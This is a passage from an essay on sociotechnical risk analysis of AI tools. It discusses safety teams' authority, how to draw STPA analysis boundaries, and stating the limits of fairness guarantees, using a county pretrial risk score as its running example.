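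A named owner also needs the power to act. Rismani and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who assessed risks but had no authority over the product, and product teams had strong reasons to launch on time. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who are relentlessly critical of a plan. A company could also let the safety team delay a launch.

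### Where does the analysis stop?

An analyst who follows every connection in a system will never finish. A court's decisions, for example, depend on its judges, who may depend on voters, who may depend on the local news. STPA partly addresses this by drawing the boundary around what the people using the analysis can control. This works well for the pharmacy's app, but less well for the developer of the underlying model, who doesn't know what every customer will build with it. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague as a boundary for an image tool, so they drew the boundary around making and sharing a particular image.

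Requiring an analysis to include one technical and one social element makes the task manageable, but the rule is easy to satisfy without learning much. A vendor could include the judge, assume that she always follows the score, and call the analysis sociotechnical. A better test is whether a wider boundary could change the decision. A county that would reject a tool if its judges ignored advice to release people has to study the judges, but it can leave out the local news if no plausible finding about it would affect the choice.

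Even a good analysis leaves something out, so Selbst and colleagues ask researchers to state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. The vendor in the earlier example could write: "Among 4,000 people released in this county in 2025, the score's false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by less than two percentage points. We did not study judges' decisions or any other county."

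Stating a limit takes almost no effort, and researchers can do it without ever visiting a courtroom. But people can ignore a stated limit. One data scientist similarly got around Fairlearn's lack of a pass mark by using one from another toolkit. A county could make the limit harder to ignore by writing it into the contract, requiring the vendor to retest the tool whenever clerks change how they record a missed hearing.
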